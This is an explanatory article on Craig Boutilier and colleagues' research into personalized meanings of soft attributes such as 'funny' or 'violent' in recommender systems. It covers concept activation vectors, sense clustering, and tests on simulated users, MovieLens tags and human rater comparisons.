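# Craig Boutilier's work on soft attributes and personal word meanings in recommender systems

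## Soft attributes and the case for personal meanings

A recommender system selects films, songs, products or restaurants for a particular person from a catalog too large to browse. Most recommenders work from what people click, watch, buy or rate. Some also accept requests in ordinary language, but the words in a request can mean different things to different people. For example, a user types "I'd like to watch something funny", and the system returns films that somebody has classified as comedies. Whether a film is funny depends partly on who is watching, so some of these comedies will not amuse this user, while some films classified as drama or crime might.

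*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, by Göpfert, Chow and colleagues (2022), proposed looking for the meanings of such words in the numbers that a recommender has already learned from ratings, and letting a word's meaning differ between users. The paper appeared at the Web Conference in Lyon. Christina Göpfert, then at Bielefeld University, wrote it with Yinlam Chow, Chih-wei Hsu, Deepak Ramachandran and Craig Boutilier of Google Research, and with Ivan Vendrov and Tyler Lu, who had both left Google Research by the time it appeared. Alex Haig, Hubert Pham and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh joined them for an extended version with the same title, published in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2024).

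Boutilier, the last-named author on both versions, is a Principal Scientist at Google, according to his Google Research profile, *Craig Boutilier*. He received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1992, later chaired its computer science department, and moved to Google in 2015. He studies decision making under uncertainty, including how a system can learn what a person wants without asking too much. The work on word meanings is part of his wider writing on whom recommenders benefit, which also includes a 2021 simulation study of how the interests of users and content providers interact. Ruohan Zhan is the first author of that study, which is listed on Webis' bibliography page, *Craig Boutilier*.

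### Ratings without a vocabulary

Collaborative filtering means predicting what a person will like from the ratings or behavior of many people. The raw material is a large table with a row for each item, a column for each user, and a rating wherever a user has rated an item. Most cells are empty, and the task is to predict what would stand in them. A common method gives every user a list of numbers *p* and every item a list of numbers *q* of the same length. These lists are embeddings. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two:

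*p* · *q* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

If each embedding is a list of only two numbers, a user at (2, −1) and a film at (1.5, 0.5) give a predicted rating of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. A film at (2, −0.5) gets 4.5 for the same user, so it ranks higher. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted ratings are close to the ratings people gave. Matrix factorization adjusts the embeddings directly. In the "two-tower" design that Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) assume in the preprint of their extended version, one neural network produces the user embeddings, another produces the item embeddings, and the two are trained together.

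One can think of an item's numbers as hidden features and a user's numbers as the weights that user puts on them, but the features have no names. The model is trained only to predict ratings accurately, so nothing ties the third number to violence or the seventh to wit. Rotating the user and item embeddings together would even change all the individual numbers while leaving every predicted rating the same. A user who looked at the embedding of a favorite film would learn nothing from it and couldn't say which number ought to be larger.

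Göpfert and colleagues point out that for films, music and news, what people rate or consume generally predicts their preferences far better than genre, artist or director. Going back to these catalog attributes is therefore not much of a remedy. The model that best predicts taste contains no descriptive terms, so users can rate more items or ask for "more like this" but cannot ask for the same thing with less violence.

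### Hard attributes, soft attributes and tags

A hard attribute is a property with an agreed source of truth, such as a film's director or a camera's price, whereas a property like "funny" has no such source. In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) define a soft attribute as a property that is not a verifiable fact everyone could agree on, but that one item can meaningfully be said to have more of than another. Their example is a recorded conversation about the film *Zodiac*. The speaker liked how immersive it was and how deeply it went into its period, and felt close to a main character who was "awkward and bumbly". Most of these descriptions would be hard to apply to the film as definitive labels, but a good human adviser would remember such comments for next time.

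The obvious evidence about such properties is tags, the words that users attach to items. MovieLens, a film-rating site whose data is widely used in research, has a large collection of them. Balog and colleagues give several reasons why tags fall short. A user either applies the tag "violent" or does not, so a film with one fistfight and a film that is a continuous massacre count as equal if both carry it. An experiment that only compares tagged with untagged films therefore cannot show whether a method ranks the violent ones correctly. Tagging sites also tend to show users the labels that others have already chosen, which keeps the vocabulary consistent but pushes people who mean different things toward the same word. Finally, much of what people say in conversation never becomes a tag. Of the soft attributes that Balog and colleagues drew from real conversations about films, only 47% appeared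 in the Tag Genome, a standard collection of MovieLens tags.

Not every soft attribute applies to every film. "Realistic CGI", for example, can rank only films that use computer-generated images. A system would therefore need a partial ordering of the items for each user, in which some pairs cannot be compared. Tag data records who applied each tag, and any attempt to find personal meanings in the data depends on that information.

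The need for an ordering is clearest in critiquing, an old technique in which a user steers recommendations by asking for more or less of an attribute than the items shown have. Critiquing works well with hard attributes. If a shopper asks for a cheaper camera, or one with a stronger zoom, the system can compare the values listed in the catalog. When a viewer asks for something like the film on screen but "less violent", the catalog has no such values to compare, and it is unclear whose judgment of violence should count.

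### Disagreement as information

In *Subjective Attributes in Conversational Recommendation Systems*, Radlinski, Boutilier and colleagues (2022) argue against averaging users' judgments, which would treat the majority's view that one film is more violent than another as fact and dissenters as mistaken. They call an attribute subjective when a significant number of users disagree about which items it applies to, and the disagreement is both reliable (chance cannot explain it) and robust (differences of circumstance cannot explain it). They separate this from vagueness and missing information. Two readers who know a novel's plot equally well may still disagree over whether it is predictable, and telling them more about the book would not resolve the disagreement.

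If that is right, the usual way of cleaning data is harmful here. People who crowdsource labels commonly measure how far workers agree and treat disagreement as error. A worker who consistently calls slapstick unfunny would look careless by that standard, even though those labels are useful information about one kind of viewer. Radlinski and colleagues conclude that agreement may be the wrong check on data meant to record disagreement. They also object to newer neural systems that represent "funny" by a single vector for everybody, which improves on the genre label but still assumes one meaning.

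They sort subjectivity into three kinds. The simplest is degree subjectivity, where users agree on how items rank but disagree on where a word starts to apply. Two shoppers who see the same prices can disagree on which cameras are "inexpensive" because their budgets differ. Even a word that describes a hard attribute, such as price, can therefore have a personal meaning.

Semantic subjectivity, which Göpfert and colleagues call subjectivity of sense, is a deeper difference in which people mean different things by the same word. One person uses "funny" for clever dialogue, dark humor or political satire, while another uses it for physical comedy. Adjusting the threshold for "funny" cannot reconcile the two uses, because these people would rank some pairs of films in opposite orders. Other examples are "thought-provoking" films, "healthy" restaurants and "interesting" museums.

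In the third kind, compositional subjectivity, a word is shorthand for a combination of more basic attributes, and people combine different ones. A young parent who wants a "safe" car may mean child restraints, traction control and a good crash-test rating. A sports-car enthusiast may mean high-performance brakes, racing seats and a display projected on the windshield. The system can ask for the definition directly ("Does crash-test rating matter to you?") without showing any cars, whereas to learn what someone means by "funny" it generally has to collect that person's judgments of particular films. The border between these two kinds depends partly on the catalog. If a film catalog recorded how much slapstick and satire each film has, much of the disagreement over "funny" would become compositional.

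Context complicates all three. A restaurant that counts as "posh" in a user's home town may not count as posh abroad, and music that is "chill" at six in the evening may not be at two in the morning. A viewer's threshold for "violent" drops when small children are in the room. A camera may seem expensive only because of the other items in the slate, the set shown at one time. Meanings also drift as people learn, so a listener with some training may come to use "sophisticated" for different music. A system with a few remarks from each user could easily mistake the effect of the occasion for a difference between users.

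The main practical objection to personal meanings is the scarcity of data. A recommender often has only a handful of data points for a user, and hardly ever enough uses of one word by one person to fit a private definition. Radlinski and colleagues expect two regularities to help. Different senses of "funny" should resemble each other more than two unrelated words do, and large groups of users should share roughly the same sense, so a system could learn a sense from the group and then work out which group a user belongs to. The first regularity also creates a problem, because senses that overlap heavily are hard to tell apart. Both regularities are conjectures, and the paper, presented in a "Blue Sky" track at AAAI, a large AI conference, contains no experiments. Radlinski and colleagues say that data is needed to determine how common subjectivity is and how much it affects recommendations.

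### A word as a line or a ball

To use a personal meaning, a recommender needs to connect the word with its item embeddings. Radlinski and colleagues compare two ways to do this. In "ball" semantics, a word is a point in the same space as the items, and an item has more of the attribute the closer it lies to that point. The items to which a user would apply the word fill a ball around the point, and the ball is larger for a user who applies the word more freely. In "line" semantics, a word is a direction, and an item has more of the attribute the further along that direction its embedding projects.

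The line has two advantages. It deals naturally with opposites: if "spicy" points one way, "bland" points the other, whereas the opposite of a ball is everything outside it, which is not a ball. Words also combine more easily. A request for a film that is funny, short on violence and thought-provoking sets a cutoff along each of three directions, and some region of the space will always satisfy all of them so long as there are fewer words than dimensions. Three balls may have no point in common. (A region of the space may of course still have no film in it.)

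The line also illustrates the first two kinds of subjectivity. Users who differ only in degree share a direction but have different cutoffs along it, while users who differ in sense have different directions. Radlinski and colleagues concede that simple geometry cannot capture analogies, such as when a listener calls a song "spicy".

### From safe cars to cute ones

Boutilier had worked on the compositional case more than a decade earlier, at the University of Toronto. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, considered a buyer who wants a "safe" car and has a private definition of safety based on catalog features. In their model, each car *x* has a known value *r*(*x*) to the buyer, plus a bonus *p* if it meets the definition. The system asks questions of the form "do you consider this car to be safe?", and each answer rules out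 some possible definitions.

The system aims to learn only enough to make a good recommendation. For every definition that is still possible, it works out how much the buyer would lose by taking a given car instead of the best one. The largest of these losses is that car's maximum regret. The system recommends the car with the smallest maximum regret and stops asking questions once that regret is small enough. Suppose the best car overall is worth 90 to the buyer without any bonus for safety, the bonus is 10, and the best car that could still turn out to be safe is worth 75. Even with the bonus, that car reaches only 85, so the system doesn't need to ask anything more about what the buyer means by "safe".

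Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with 30 yes-or-no features. When the bonus was 5% of the highest possible value, about five questions were enough to cut the maximum regret by 80%. When the bonus was 50%, it took about 25. A strategy that tried to identify the definition itself needed from nearly 30 to over 60 questions. The experiments involved no human buyers, and 25 questions about individual cars is a lot for a buyer to answer. They also assumed that the system already knew everything else about the buyer's preferences. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) dropped that assumption in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*. Their system learned the definition and the preferences together, because finishing either task first would mean asking questions whose answers turn out not to matter.

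All of this requires the feature to have a definition. A footnote in the 2009 paper sets aside features that have none, such as visual ones, and suggests collaborative filtering for them. Boutilier took up this harder case in slides for a talk, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (2009), using the example of a "cute" car. People disagree about which cars are cute, and no list of catalog features would settle the question. The slides sketch an approach, developed with Laurent Charlin and Rich Zemel, that jointly fits a table of ratings and a table of who called which car "cute", so that the system can predict whether a person would use the word for cars they have not yet judged. Boutilier reported encouraging preliminary results, but only on synthetic data.

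Göpfert and colleagues call the subjectivity in the 2009 and 2010 papers "a very different notion" from their own. That is fair for "safe" applied to a car, since a buyer could in principle spell out what the word means to them. But "cute" applied to a car is much more like "funny" applied to a film. By 2022, the order of the work had changed. Göpfert and colleagues train the recommender on ratings alone, and only then search its embeddings for a direction, called a concept activation vector, that fits how people use a word.

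## How the method finds what a word means

### From zebras to films

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) began as a way to inspect image classifiers. A neural network that recognizes animals turns each photograph into a list of unlabeled numbers at every layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether a trained network had formed concepts that people would recognize, such as stripes. They ran photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, recorded the numbers at one layer, and fitted a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The CAV is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough to find this direction.

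Finding a direction does not show that the network uses it. To test this for zebras, Kim and colleagues calculated, for each zebra photograph, whether a tiny step along the "stripes" direction would raise or lower the "zebra" output. The share of photographs for which the output rises is the TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs"), and a score near 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect. Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and rejected a concept if its scores did not consistently differ from 0.5.

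Göpfert and colleagues apply the search for a direction to recommenders. Films replace photographs, the item embedding replaces the layer, and the tag "violent" replaces stripes. In a footnote, they say that one could also test how strongly a predicted rating depends on a film's violence, but that this was not their aim. For a simple recommender, the test would be a one-line calculation. The predicted rating is *p* · *q*, so moving a film a distance *t* along a direction *v* changes the rating by *t* × (*p* · *v*). The change depends on the user, as expected, since some viewers like violence and others avoid it.

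Göpfert and colleagues credit Gantner and colleagues with the earlier idea of using a trained recommender to find what tags mean. In 2010, Gantner's group expressed tags as combinations of a recommender's hidden features to handle items that had no ratings yet. The newer work adds personal meanings and the use of a network's inner layers.

### Fitting a direction to a tag

Once the recommender has learned from ratings, its embeddings stay fixed. To find a direction for "violent", Göpfert and colleagues use every user who has applied that tag at least once. The films a user tagged "violent" are positive examples, and the films the same user tagged only with other words are negative ones. A user who has applied the word before evidently knows it and is willing to use it, so leaving it off a film is probably evidence that they don't consider the film violent. This is still a guess, because someone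 who tags a war film only "Vietnam" may also think it is violent. People also choose which films to tag, and Göpfert and colleagues leave the bias this may cause to future work.

They fit the direction *v* in one of two ways. Logistic regression pools the examples of all users. Each film has an embedding *q* and a label *y*, which is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and the fitting looks for the *v* that makes this total as small as possible:

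*L*(*v*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* (*v* · *q*))) + (λ/2)(*v* · *v*)

A film adds little to the total if *v* · *q* is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label. The last term keeps *v* short, which limits the influence of a few odd tags, and λ sets the strength of that term.

The alternative, called RankNet after an earlier method for learning rankings, never compares one user's labels with another's. It forms pairs within each user's own tags, where *i* is a film that the user tagged "violent" and *j* is a film that the user tagged otherwise:

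*L*(*v*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−*v* · (*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ))) + (λ/2)(*v* · *v*)

The sum runs over all users and all their pairs. A pair adds little if the tagged film lies well ahead of the other along *v*. (The published formula subtracts the two embeddings the other way round. This must be a slip, since it would favor directions that put the untagged film first.)

With either loss, a film's score for violence is *v* · *q*. The quality of a direction is the share of these within-user pairs in which the tagged film scores at least as high as the other. A direction unrelated to the word would get about half of these pairs right.

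### Two thresholds, one order

Suppose a war film scores 0.9 for violence, a heist film 0.6 and a family drama 0.3. Ana calls a film violent if it scores at least 0.5, and Ben only if it scores at least 0.8. Cleo uses the word to mean emotional cruelty, and the family drama has much more of that than the other two films, which have little.

| User | Films tagged "violent" | Pairs that follow |
|---|---|---|
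| Ana | War film, heist film | War film above drama; heist film above drama |
| Ben | War film | War film above heist film; war film above drama |
| Cleo | Family drama | Drama above war film; drama above heist film |

Ana and Ben differ only in how violent a film must be before they tag it as violent. Their labels conflict on the heist film, so logistic regression receives it once as a positive example and once as a negative one. Together, these examples pull the film's score toward zero, meaning an even chance that it is violent, as if one user had made a mistake. Yet all four of their pairs agree with the order war film, heist film, drama. Ben's strictness helps because his tags place the war film above the heist film, while Ana's do not show which of the two she finds more violent.

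Once the direction is known, Göpfert and colleagues set each user's threshold at the cutoff along *v* that misclassifies the fewest of that user's films. If a range of cutoffs does equally well, they suggest the middle of the gap between the nearest films on either side. This puts Ana's threshold at 0.45 and Ben's at 0.75, close to the true values. Few users apply a tag often enough for a reliable estimate. To address this, they suggest that the system could ask "Do you consider this movie to be violent?" about well-chosen films and narrow the range with each answer, but they have not built this.

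### Finding the senses of a word

Cleo puts the films in a different order, so no threshold works for her. The order that fits Ana and Ben gets four of the six pairs in the table right, a quality of 0.67, and no other ranking without ties does better. With a separate direction for Cleo, all six pairs could be right.

A low quality does not reveal its own cause, however. The word may have several senses, or the recommender may simply have learned nothing that corresponds to it. Göpfert and colleagues distinguish the two by splitting the users and seeing whether quality improves:

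1. Fit one direction to everybody who has used the tag, and measure its quality.
2. Divide these users into two groups and fit a direction to each group.
3. Move each user to the group whose direction puts the most of that user's pairs in the right order.
4. Fit the directions again and repeat the reassignment until the groups stop changing or the improvement becomes very small.
5. Average the quality over the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If it is clearly better than before, try again with one more group. Otherwise, stop.

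This procedure resembles *k*-means, a standard way of sorting data into clusters. It always stops, within five rounds in the experiments, but the grouping it finds may be better than similar ones without being the best overall. The method starts with the whole population and splits it, because starting with individuals and merging them would mean fitting each person's direction to only a handful of tags.

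Quality tends to rise with each added group, even when the word has no other sense. A group containing only Cleo would almost certainly get a perfect direction, because almost any three films can be put in a given order when each has dozens of numbers. The authors acknowledge that the procedure can gain accuracy by overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data. The number of senses the method finds therefore depends partly on how small a gain must be to count as negligible.

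The procedure also assumes that each user holds exactly one sense of a word. Many people would call both a slapstick comedy and a political satire funny. The method would assign such a person to whichever sense accounts for more of their tags and treat the rest as error. It would do the same to someone who uses the word differently when watching with children. The authors leave mixtures of senses to future work. A personal meaning in this method is therefore one of a few shared meanings, combined with the user's own threshold. The system has no basis for choosing a sense for a user who has never applied the tag, because that user provides no pairs.

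### Wanting a moderate amount

When violence is represented as a straight direction in the embedding space, a step of length *t* along it changes a user's predicted rating by *t* × (*p* · *v*), so every step of the same length has the same effect. Other things being equal, the model therefore predicts that the user will prefer the most violent film available if *p* · *v* is positive, and the least violent if it is negative. It cannot represent a viewer who enjoys a fairly violent thriller but dislikes both tamer films and bloodier ones.

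Göpfert and colleagues get around this by looking for the direction earlier in the network that produces the item embeddings. For example, one number in an inner layer might track violence exactly: 0.9 for the war film, 0.6 for the heist film and 0.3 for the drama. Later layers could turn it into an embedding number that rises with violence up to 0.5 and then falls, giving the three films 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. A user who puts a positive weight on this embedding number will prefer the heist film, while the war film still has the highest number in the inner layer. A straight direction in the inner layer corresponds to a curved surface in the embedding space, so a user's favorite can have a moderate amount of the attribute. In their experiments, they used three-layer networks and chose the layer whose directions best predicted tags.

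### How far to trust a direction

Göpfert and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues for the view that the choice of layer usually matters little. But in *Explaining Explainability*, a later study of image classifiers, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that directions in two layers can have the same effect on a network only under conditions that a real network is unlikely to meet. In one of their networks, the direction for a cross shape appeared to count toward a class in one layer and against it in the next. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, at 2% of the scores for a standard image classifier and 5.5% for networks trained on artificial images. Still, the layer that best predicts the tag "violent" may represent a somewhat different concept from the layers next to it.

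A more serious problem for a recommender is that directions for related concepts overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. It then correctly identified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it is unlikely to have relied on color. The TCAV score for red was still high because the direction for red overlapped with the one for triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that a concept's score includes the contribution of anything correlated with that concept. Films have many such correlations. If most films tagged "violent" are also fast-paced, the direction for violence will partly reflect pace, and a viewer who asks for less violence may also get slower films.

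Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that a direction can also depend strongly on the negative examples, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. The simplest kind of CAV, for example, is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, so the direction changes when the second average changes. Nicolson and colleagues had this problem with photographs of skin lesions. When they used random photographs as negatives, their classifiers separated medical features with an accuracy of only 50–65%. Using photographs that experts had labeled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the directions for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then more alike than those for unrelated features, apparently because they shared the same negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that these directions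 did not represent the features they were named after.

That result matters here because Göpfert and colleagues judge a direction by how well it separates a user's positives from the same user's negatives. Better separation need not mean that the direction captures the word's meaning better. If people who use the tag "violent" apply most of their other tags to crime and horror films, the direction will capture what distinguishes violent films from other crime and horror films. The direction would be different if the negatives were romantic comedies.

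Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that doubling the number of random negative examples roughly halves the variance in a concept's direction. TCAV scores can stay unstable however many examples are added, because some inputs are so close to the dividing line that the slightest change in direction flips them. Göpfert and colleagues use the directions and not the TCAV scores, so the result about directions is the relevant one. But the proof holds the positive examples fixed and assumes a plentiful supply of negatives. In tag data, positives are usually scarce, and each user's negatives are limited to the films that user has tagged. None of these three studies examined a recommender.

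### What a missing direction means

Göpfert and colleagues base their approach on the hypothesis that if a tag is useful for understanding preferences across "a broad swath of the user population", the recommender will have learned a representation of it. This is plausible because an attribute that affects many people's ratings allows the model to correct many errors, so training should leave some trace of it in the embeddings.

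They then add what they call the converse, that a tag without a direction is of limited use to people expressing their preferences. This is closer to the contrapositive ("no direction, so not useful"), and it goes further than the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, a missing direction shows only that the tag is not useful *across a broad population*. It may still be very useful to a few people, such as viewers who cannot bear films in which a dog dies. If they make up one user in 200, representing this attribute would correct few errors in predicted ratings, and the model has only 50 numbers to describe everything about each film. The attribute may well be left out, although no other word would be as helpful to these viewers.

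A direction may also be missing because people applied the tag too rarely for the method to find one. The authors used MovieLens 20M, a public dataset of 20 million film ratings in which users had also applied 30,745 different tags. More than 28,000 of these tags appear on fewer than ten films each. With 50 numbers per film, a direction can separate almost any handful of films from another, so finding a direction that fits eight films would prove nothing. The authors therefore kept only tags that ranked among the 250 most common both by number of films and by number of users, which left 164. Many of the others, such as "on dvr", were worth discarding. For the rest, nobody knows whether the recommender had learned the concept.

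The authors also dropped every tag on a film that its user had rated below four stars. This removed about half of all tag applications and meant that directions came from films people liked. A viewer who tagged a film "violent" as a complaint and gave it a low rating had no influence on the word's learned meaning, though such viewers are the most likely to ask for something less violent.

Wishes that do not show up in past ratings are a further difficulty. They need not be a problem if other people's ratings reflect them. A viewer who has only rated comedies may want to try slow, demanding films, and can simply ask for them if the model has learned that direction from other viewers. The problem is harder when a property matters to people's choices but hardly affects anyone's ratings. A parent may need to know whether a film will frighten a six-year-old, yet rate it purely on how much the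 adults enjoyed it. If most parents do this, training is unlikely to teach the model to represent the property. In the experiments, a control tag based on whether a film came out in an odd year left next to no usable direction, as the hypothesis predicts. But this shows only that a tag irrelevant to taste can leave no trace, not that every tag that matters leaves one.

If a tag has a direction in the final embedding, that direction probably affects someone's recommendations, because every number in the embedding enters into the predicted ratings and training shrinks the numbers that don't help predict anyone's ratings. However, related concepts overlap, so the effect may come from a similar property, and the tag itself may matter less to viewers than its direction suggests.

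Göpfert and colleagues give several reasons not to train the recommender on ratings and tags together, even though doing so would force the embeddings to represent neglected words. Predicting tags uses capacity that could go to predicting preferences, often without improving the recommendations. Adding new words would require retraining, whereas a direction can be added to a finished model at any time with relatively few labels. Joint training would also make the test of relevance impossible, because a model trained to represent a word no longer shows whether ratings alone would have produced that representation.

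These reasons are good ones for a company that wants to add a vocabulary to a large recommender it already runs, but they are weaker for a viewer whose word does not correspond to any direction in the model. The authors did not train a joint model for comparison. Their baseline was a tag predictor that does not use ratings, and they list a more direct comparison with other approaches as future work. It is therefore unknown how many such words joint training would recover, or how much it would reduce accuracy in predicting ratings.

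## Tests of the learned meanings on simulated data, user tags and human raters

A direction for "violent" is useful only if it ranks films roughly as people would. This is hard to check because there is no agreed record of the right order for a soft attribute. Göpfert and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users whose meanings for the attributes they had set themselves, then tried to predict tags that MovieLens users had applied. The extended version of the paper also compares the directions with the judgments of human raters.

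### A simulated population

The simulation has 25,000 users and 10,000 items, and each item has 25 hidden properties. Five of these properties have tags that users can apply. Users rate about 100 items on average, mostly ones that suit their taste. Four in five users never tag anything, and the others tag between a tenth and a half of the items they rate. In the simplest version, every user who tags applies a tag when the item's true value for that property is above 0.5, give or take a small random error.

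The tests use two measures. Pair accuracy, the quality score described earlier, is the share of users' pairs in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all items along a direction with their true order. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

When all users shared one meaning and one threshold, RankNet's directions reached a pair accuracy of 0.968 but a rank correlation of only 0.674. One likely reason for the gap is that a tag shows only which side of the threshold an item is on, so a direction can get nearly every pair right and still misorder the tagged items. That order matters when a user looking at a violent film asks for a less violent one.

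Göpfert and colleagues then gave one tag three senses, each linked to a different property, and assigned every user one of them. A single direction for all users failed almost completely, with a pair accuracy of 0.615 and a rank correlation of 0.042. Sorting the users into groups and fitting a direction to each raised accuracy to 0.922 and the correlation to 0.466. For two other tags that had only one sense, the same procedure left accuracy at 0.992 and moved the correlation from 0.636 to 0.633. They conclude that the method is unlikely to find senses that do not exist. But with accuracy already at 0.992, a false sense could hardly have improved it, and real tags leave much more room for improvement.

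The simulation also suited the method in other ways. The recommender's embeddings had 25 numbers, one for each hidden property. Each user held exactly one sense, as the method assumes, and cared only about the property they meant by the word. All three properties therefore affected many people's ratings, so learning them helped the recommender predict those ratings. The experiment shows that the method can recover the kind of senses it is designed to find, but it does not test whether real words have them.

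A further experiment varied the users' thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. RankNet's rank correlation was 0.671 and logistic regression's was 0.566, which Boutilier and his coauthors take as proof that a method must allow for different thresholds. However, the gap was the same when all thresholds were equal (0.674 to 0.569), so RankNet's lead is not in itself a sign that thresholds differ. They later interpret it as one in the MovieLens data. The gap did widen when users preferred moderate amounts of an attribute, from 0.105 to 0.137 for directions in the final embedding.

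### Predicting real tags

Training used about three quarters of the tag applications for the 164 MovieLens tags that survived filtering, and testing used the rest. Average accuracy was 0.803 for RankNet, 0.727 for logistic regression and 0.715 for PITF, the tag predictor that does not use ratings.

These figures are not on the same scale, a problem the authors do not discuss. For logistic regression and PITF, accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers about whether a user's tag applies to a film. For RankNet, it is the share of pairs in the right order, which is an easier task. Suppose the scores of tagged and untagged films form two bell curves of equal size and width, *d* standard deviations apart. The best cutoff then gets Φ(*d*/2) of the yes-or-no answers right, while Φ(*d*/√2) of the pairs are in the right order, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d* is 1.21,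 the first share is 0.727 and the second is 0.803.

A single direction could produce both reported figures. Real scores are less regular, so this doesn't prove that the two methods did equally well, but the gap is weak evidence that RankNet learned better directions or that users' thresholds differ. The lead over PITF is also smaller than it looks. Only logistic regression is measured in the same way as PITF, and it leads by just 0.012, or by 0.03 with directions from the network's inner layers.

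Comparing different words under one method avoids this problem. RankNet scored 0.905 for "sci-fi" and 0.775 for "funny", and Göpfert and colleagues place "sci-fi" among the least subjective of 13 tags they examined and "funny" among the most. But a low score can have causes other than subjectivity, such as users leaving the tag off films they find funny. LambdaRank, a variant of RankNet, scored 0.605 for "funny" on the same data, so the result also depends heavily on the training method.

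### Merged words and a meaningless one

MovieLens does not record which sense of a word a user had in mind, so Boutilier and his coauthors created tags whose senses they knew. They used "monsters" to replace the tag "zombies" for some users, "ghosts" for others, and "vampires" for the rest. They built "funny" from parody, satire and dark humor, "intrigue" from corruption, conspiracy and politics, and "relationship" from family, friendship and love story.

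For comparison, they added four genre tags from the catalog and the "odd year" tag, which should be unrelated to taste. The table gives RankNet's accuracy for each word. The last column shows how much of the remaining error disappeared when the method could separate senses.

| Tag | One direction | Separate senses | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters (merged) | 0.718 | 0.892 | 0.174 | 62% |
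| Funny (merged) | 0.705 | 0.874 | 0.169 | 57% |
| Intrigue (merged) | 0.660 | 0.834 | 0.174 | 51% |
| Relationship (merged) | 0.634 | 0.840 | 0.206 | 56% |
| Comedy | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.056 | 15% |
| Horror | 0.790 | 0.833 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Fantasy | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.046 | 21% |
| Romance | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.019 | 7% |
| Odd year | 0.505 | 0.593 | 0.088 | 18% |

With one direction for all users, "odd year" did no better than guessing, as it should. Splitting the users into groups raised its accuracy by almost 0.09, even though "odd year" has only one meaning. The gain is probably due to overfitting, a risk the authors acknowledge.

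Overfitting could improve results on the held-out data here, though it usually doesn't. The data were split by user-film pair, so one person's tag on a film may be in the training data while another person's tag on the same film is in the test data. A direction that has partly memorized which films carry a tag would therefore score higher.

The gain for "odd year" is about half that of the merged words, but "odd year" started with far more errors to remove. Training removed 51–62% of the errors for the merged words and 7–21% for the other tags, so most of the improvement for the merged words probably comes from separating their senses. However, the authors built those senses into the test, and some are as different as zombies and ghosts. Real viewers' senses of "funny" probably overlap much more, and the test doesn't measure how many viewers hold them.

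### Asking people to compare films

The most direct evidence comes from the SoftAttributes dataset, in which people say which films have more of an attribute. Balog and colleagues took the attributes from more than 500 recorded conversations about film preferences. They searched for remarks containing "more", "less" or "too", removed expressions that people found hard to interpret, and sampled 60 of the remaining 173 attributes. Göpfert and colleagues describe the source as Amazon reviews, but Balog's group used those reviews to build its simpler ranking methods.

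The raters were native English speakers in the United States and Canada. Each first marked the films they had seen from the 300 most popular in MovieLens 20M. For each attribute, a rater then saw a reference film and usually ten others, all of which they had seen, and dragged each of the others into one of three groups. For violence, for example, the groups were less violent than the reference film, about as violent, and more violent. Raters judged every film they were shown, so nobody has to guess what a missing tag means. The published file, by Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, contains 5,991 of these sortings by 100 raters, which yield about 250,000 comparisons between films.

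Balog and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of films that more than one rater had compared on the same attribute. They counted two raters as agreeing if both chose the same film or if at least one called the films about equal. Agreement was 0.962 for "scary", 0.949 for "funny" and 0.946 for "violent", but only 0.791 for "boring" and 0.766 for "overrated".

Even the low scores look fairly high, partly because the published formula gives a pair half a point when its two judges flatly contradict each other. Most pairs had only two judges. If every pair had exactly two, a score of 0.766 would mean that the judges contradicted each other on about 47% of pairs, which is close to what guessing would produce. For "funny", they would have contradicted each other on about 10% of pairs.

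The high agreement on "funny" surprised Balog and colleagues, and it fits poorly with the MovieLens result that "funny" is among the most subjective tags. The choice of films may explain part of the difference. The researchers chose films for each rater from across an attribute's range, so many pairs probably compared a comedy with a film that has few jokes. People who disagree about satire and slapstick can still agree on those pairs. Missing tags may explain some of the rest, since they make people's use of any word look less consistent than it is.

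Raters can also disagree without meaning different things by a word. Radlinski and colleagues require the disagreement to be reliable, so that chance cannot explain it. With 100 raters and 60 attributes, the 5,991 sortings provide almost exactly one per rater and attribute. The data therefore cannot show whether a rater who called one film more "original" than another would do so again a week later.

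### Comparing the directions with the raters

To score a direction, Balog and colleagues extended a standard measure called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma:

*G*′ = [(*A*₁ − *D*₁) + 2(*A*₂ − *D*₂)] / [(*A*₁ + *D*₁) + 2(*A*₂ + *D*₂)]

*A* is the number of pairs that the direction and the rater put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. The subscript 1 marks pairs from neighboring groups, such as "less" and "about the same". The subscript 2 marks pairs with one film from the "less" group and one from the "more" group, which count double. Pairs within a group are not counted. The share of agreeing pairs, with the same double counting, is (1 + *G*′)/2, so a gamma of 0 means 50% agreement and a gamma of 0.5 means 75%.

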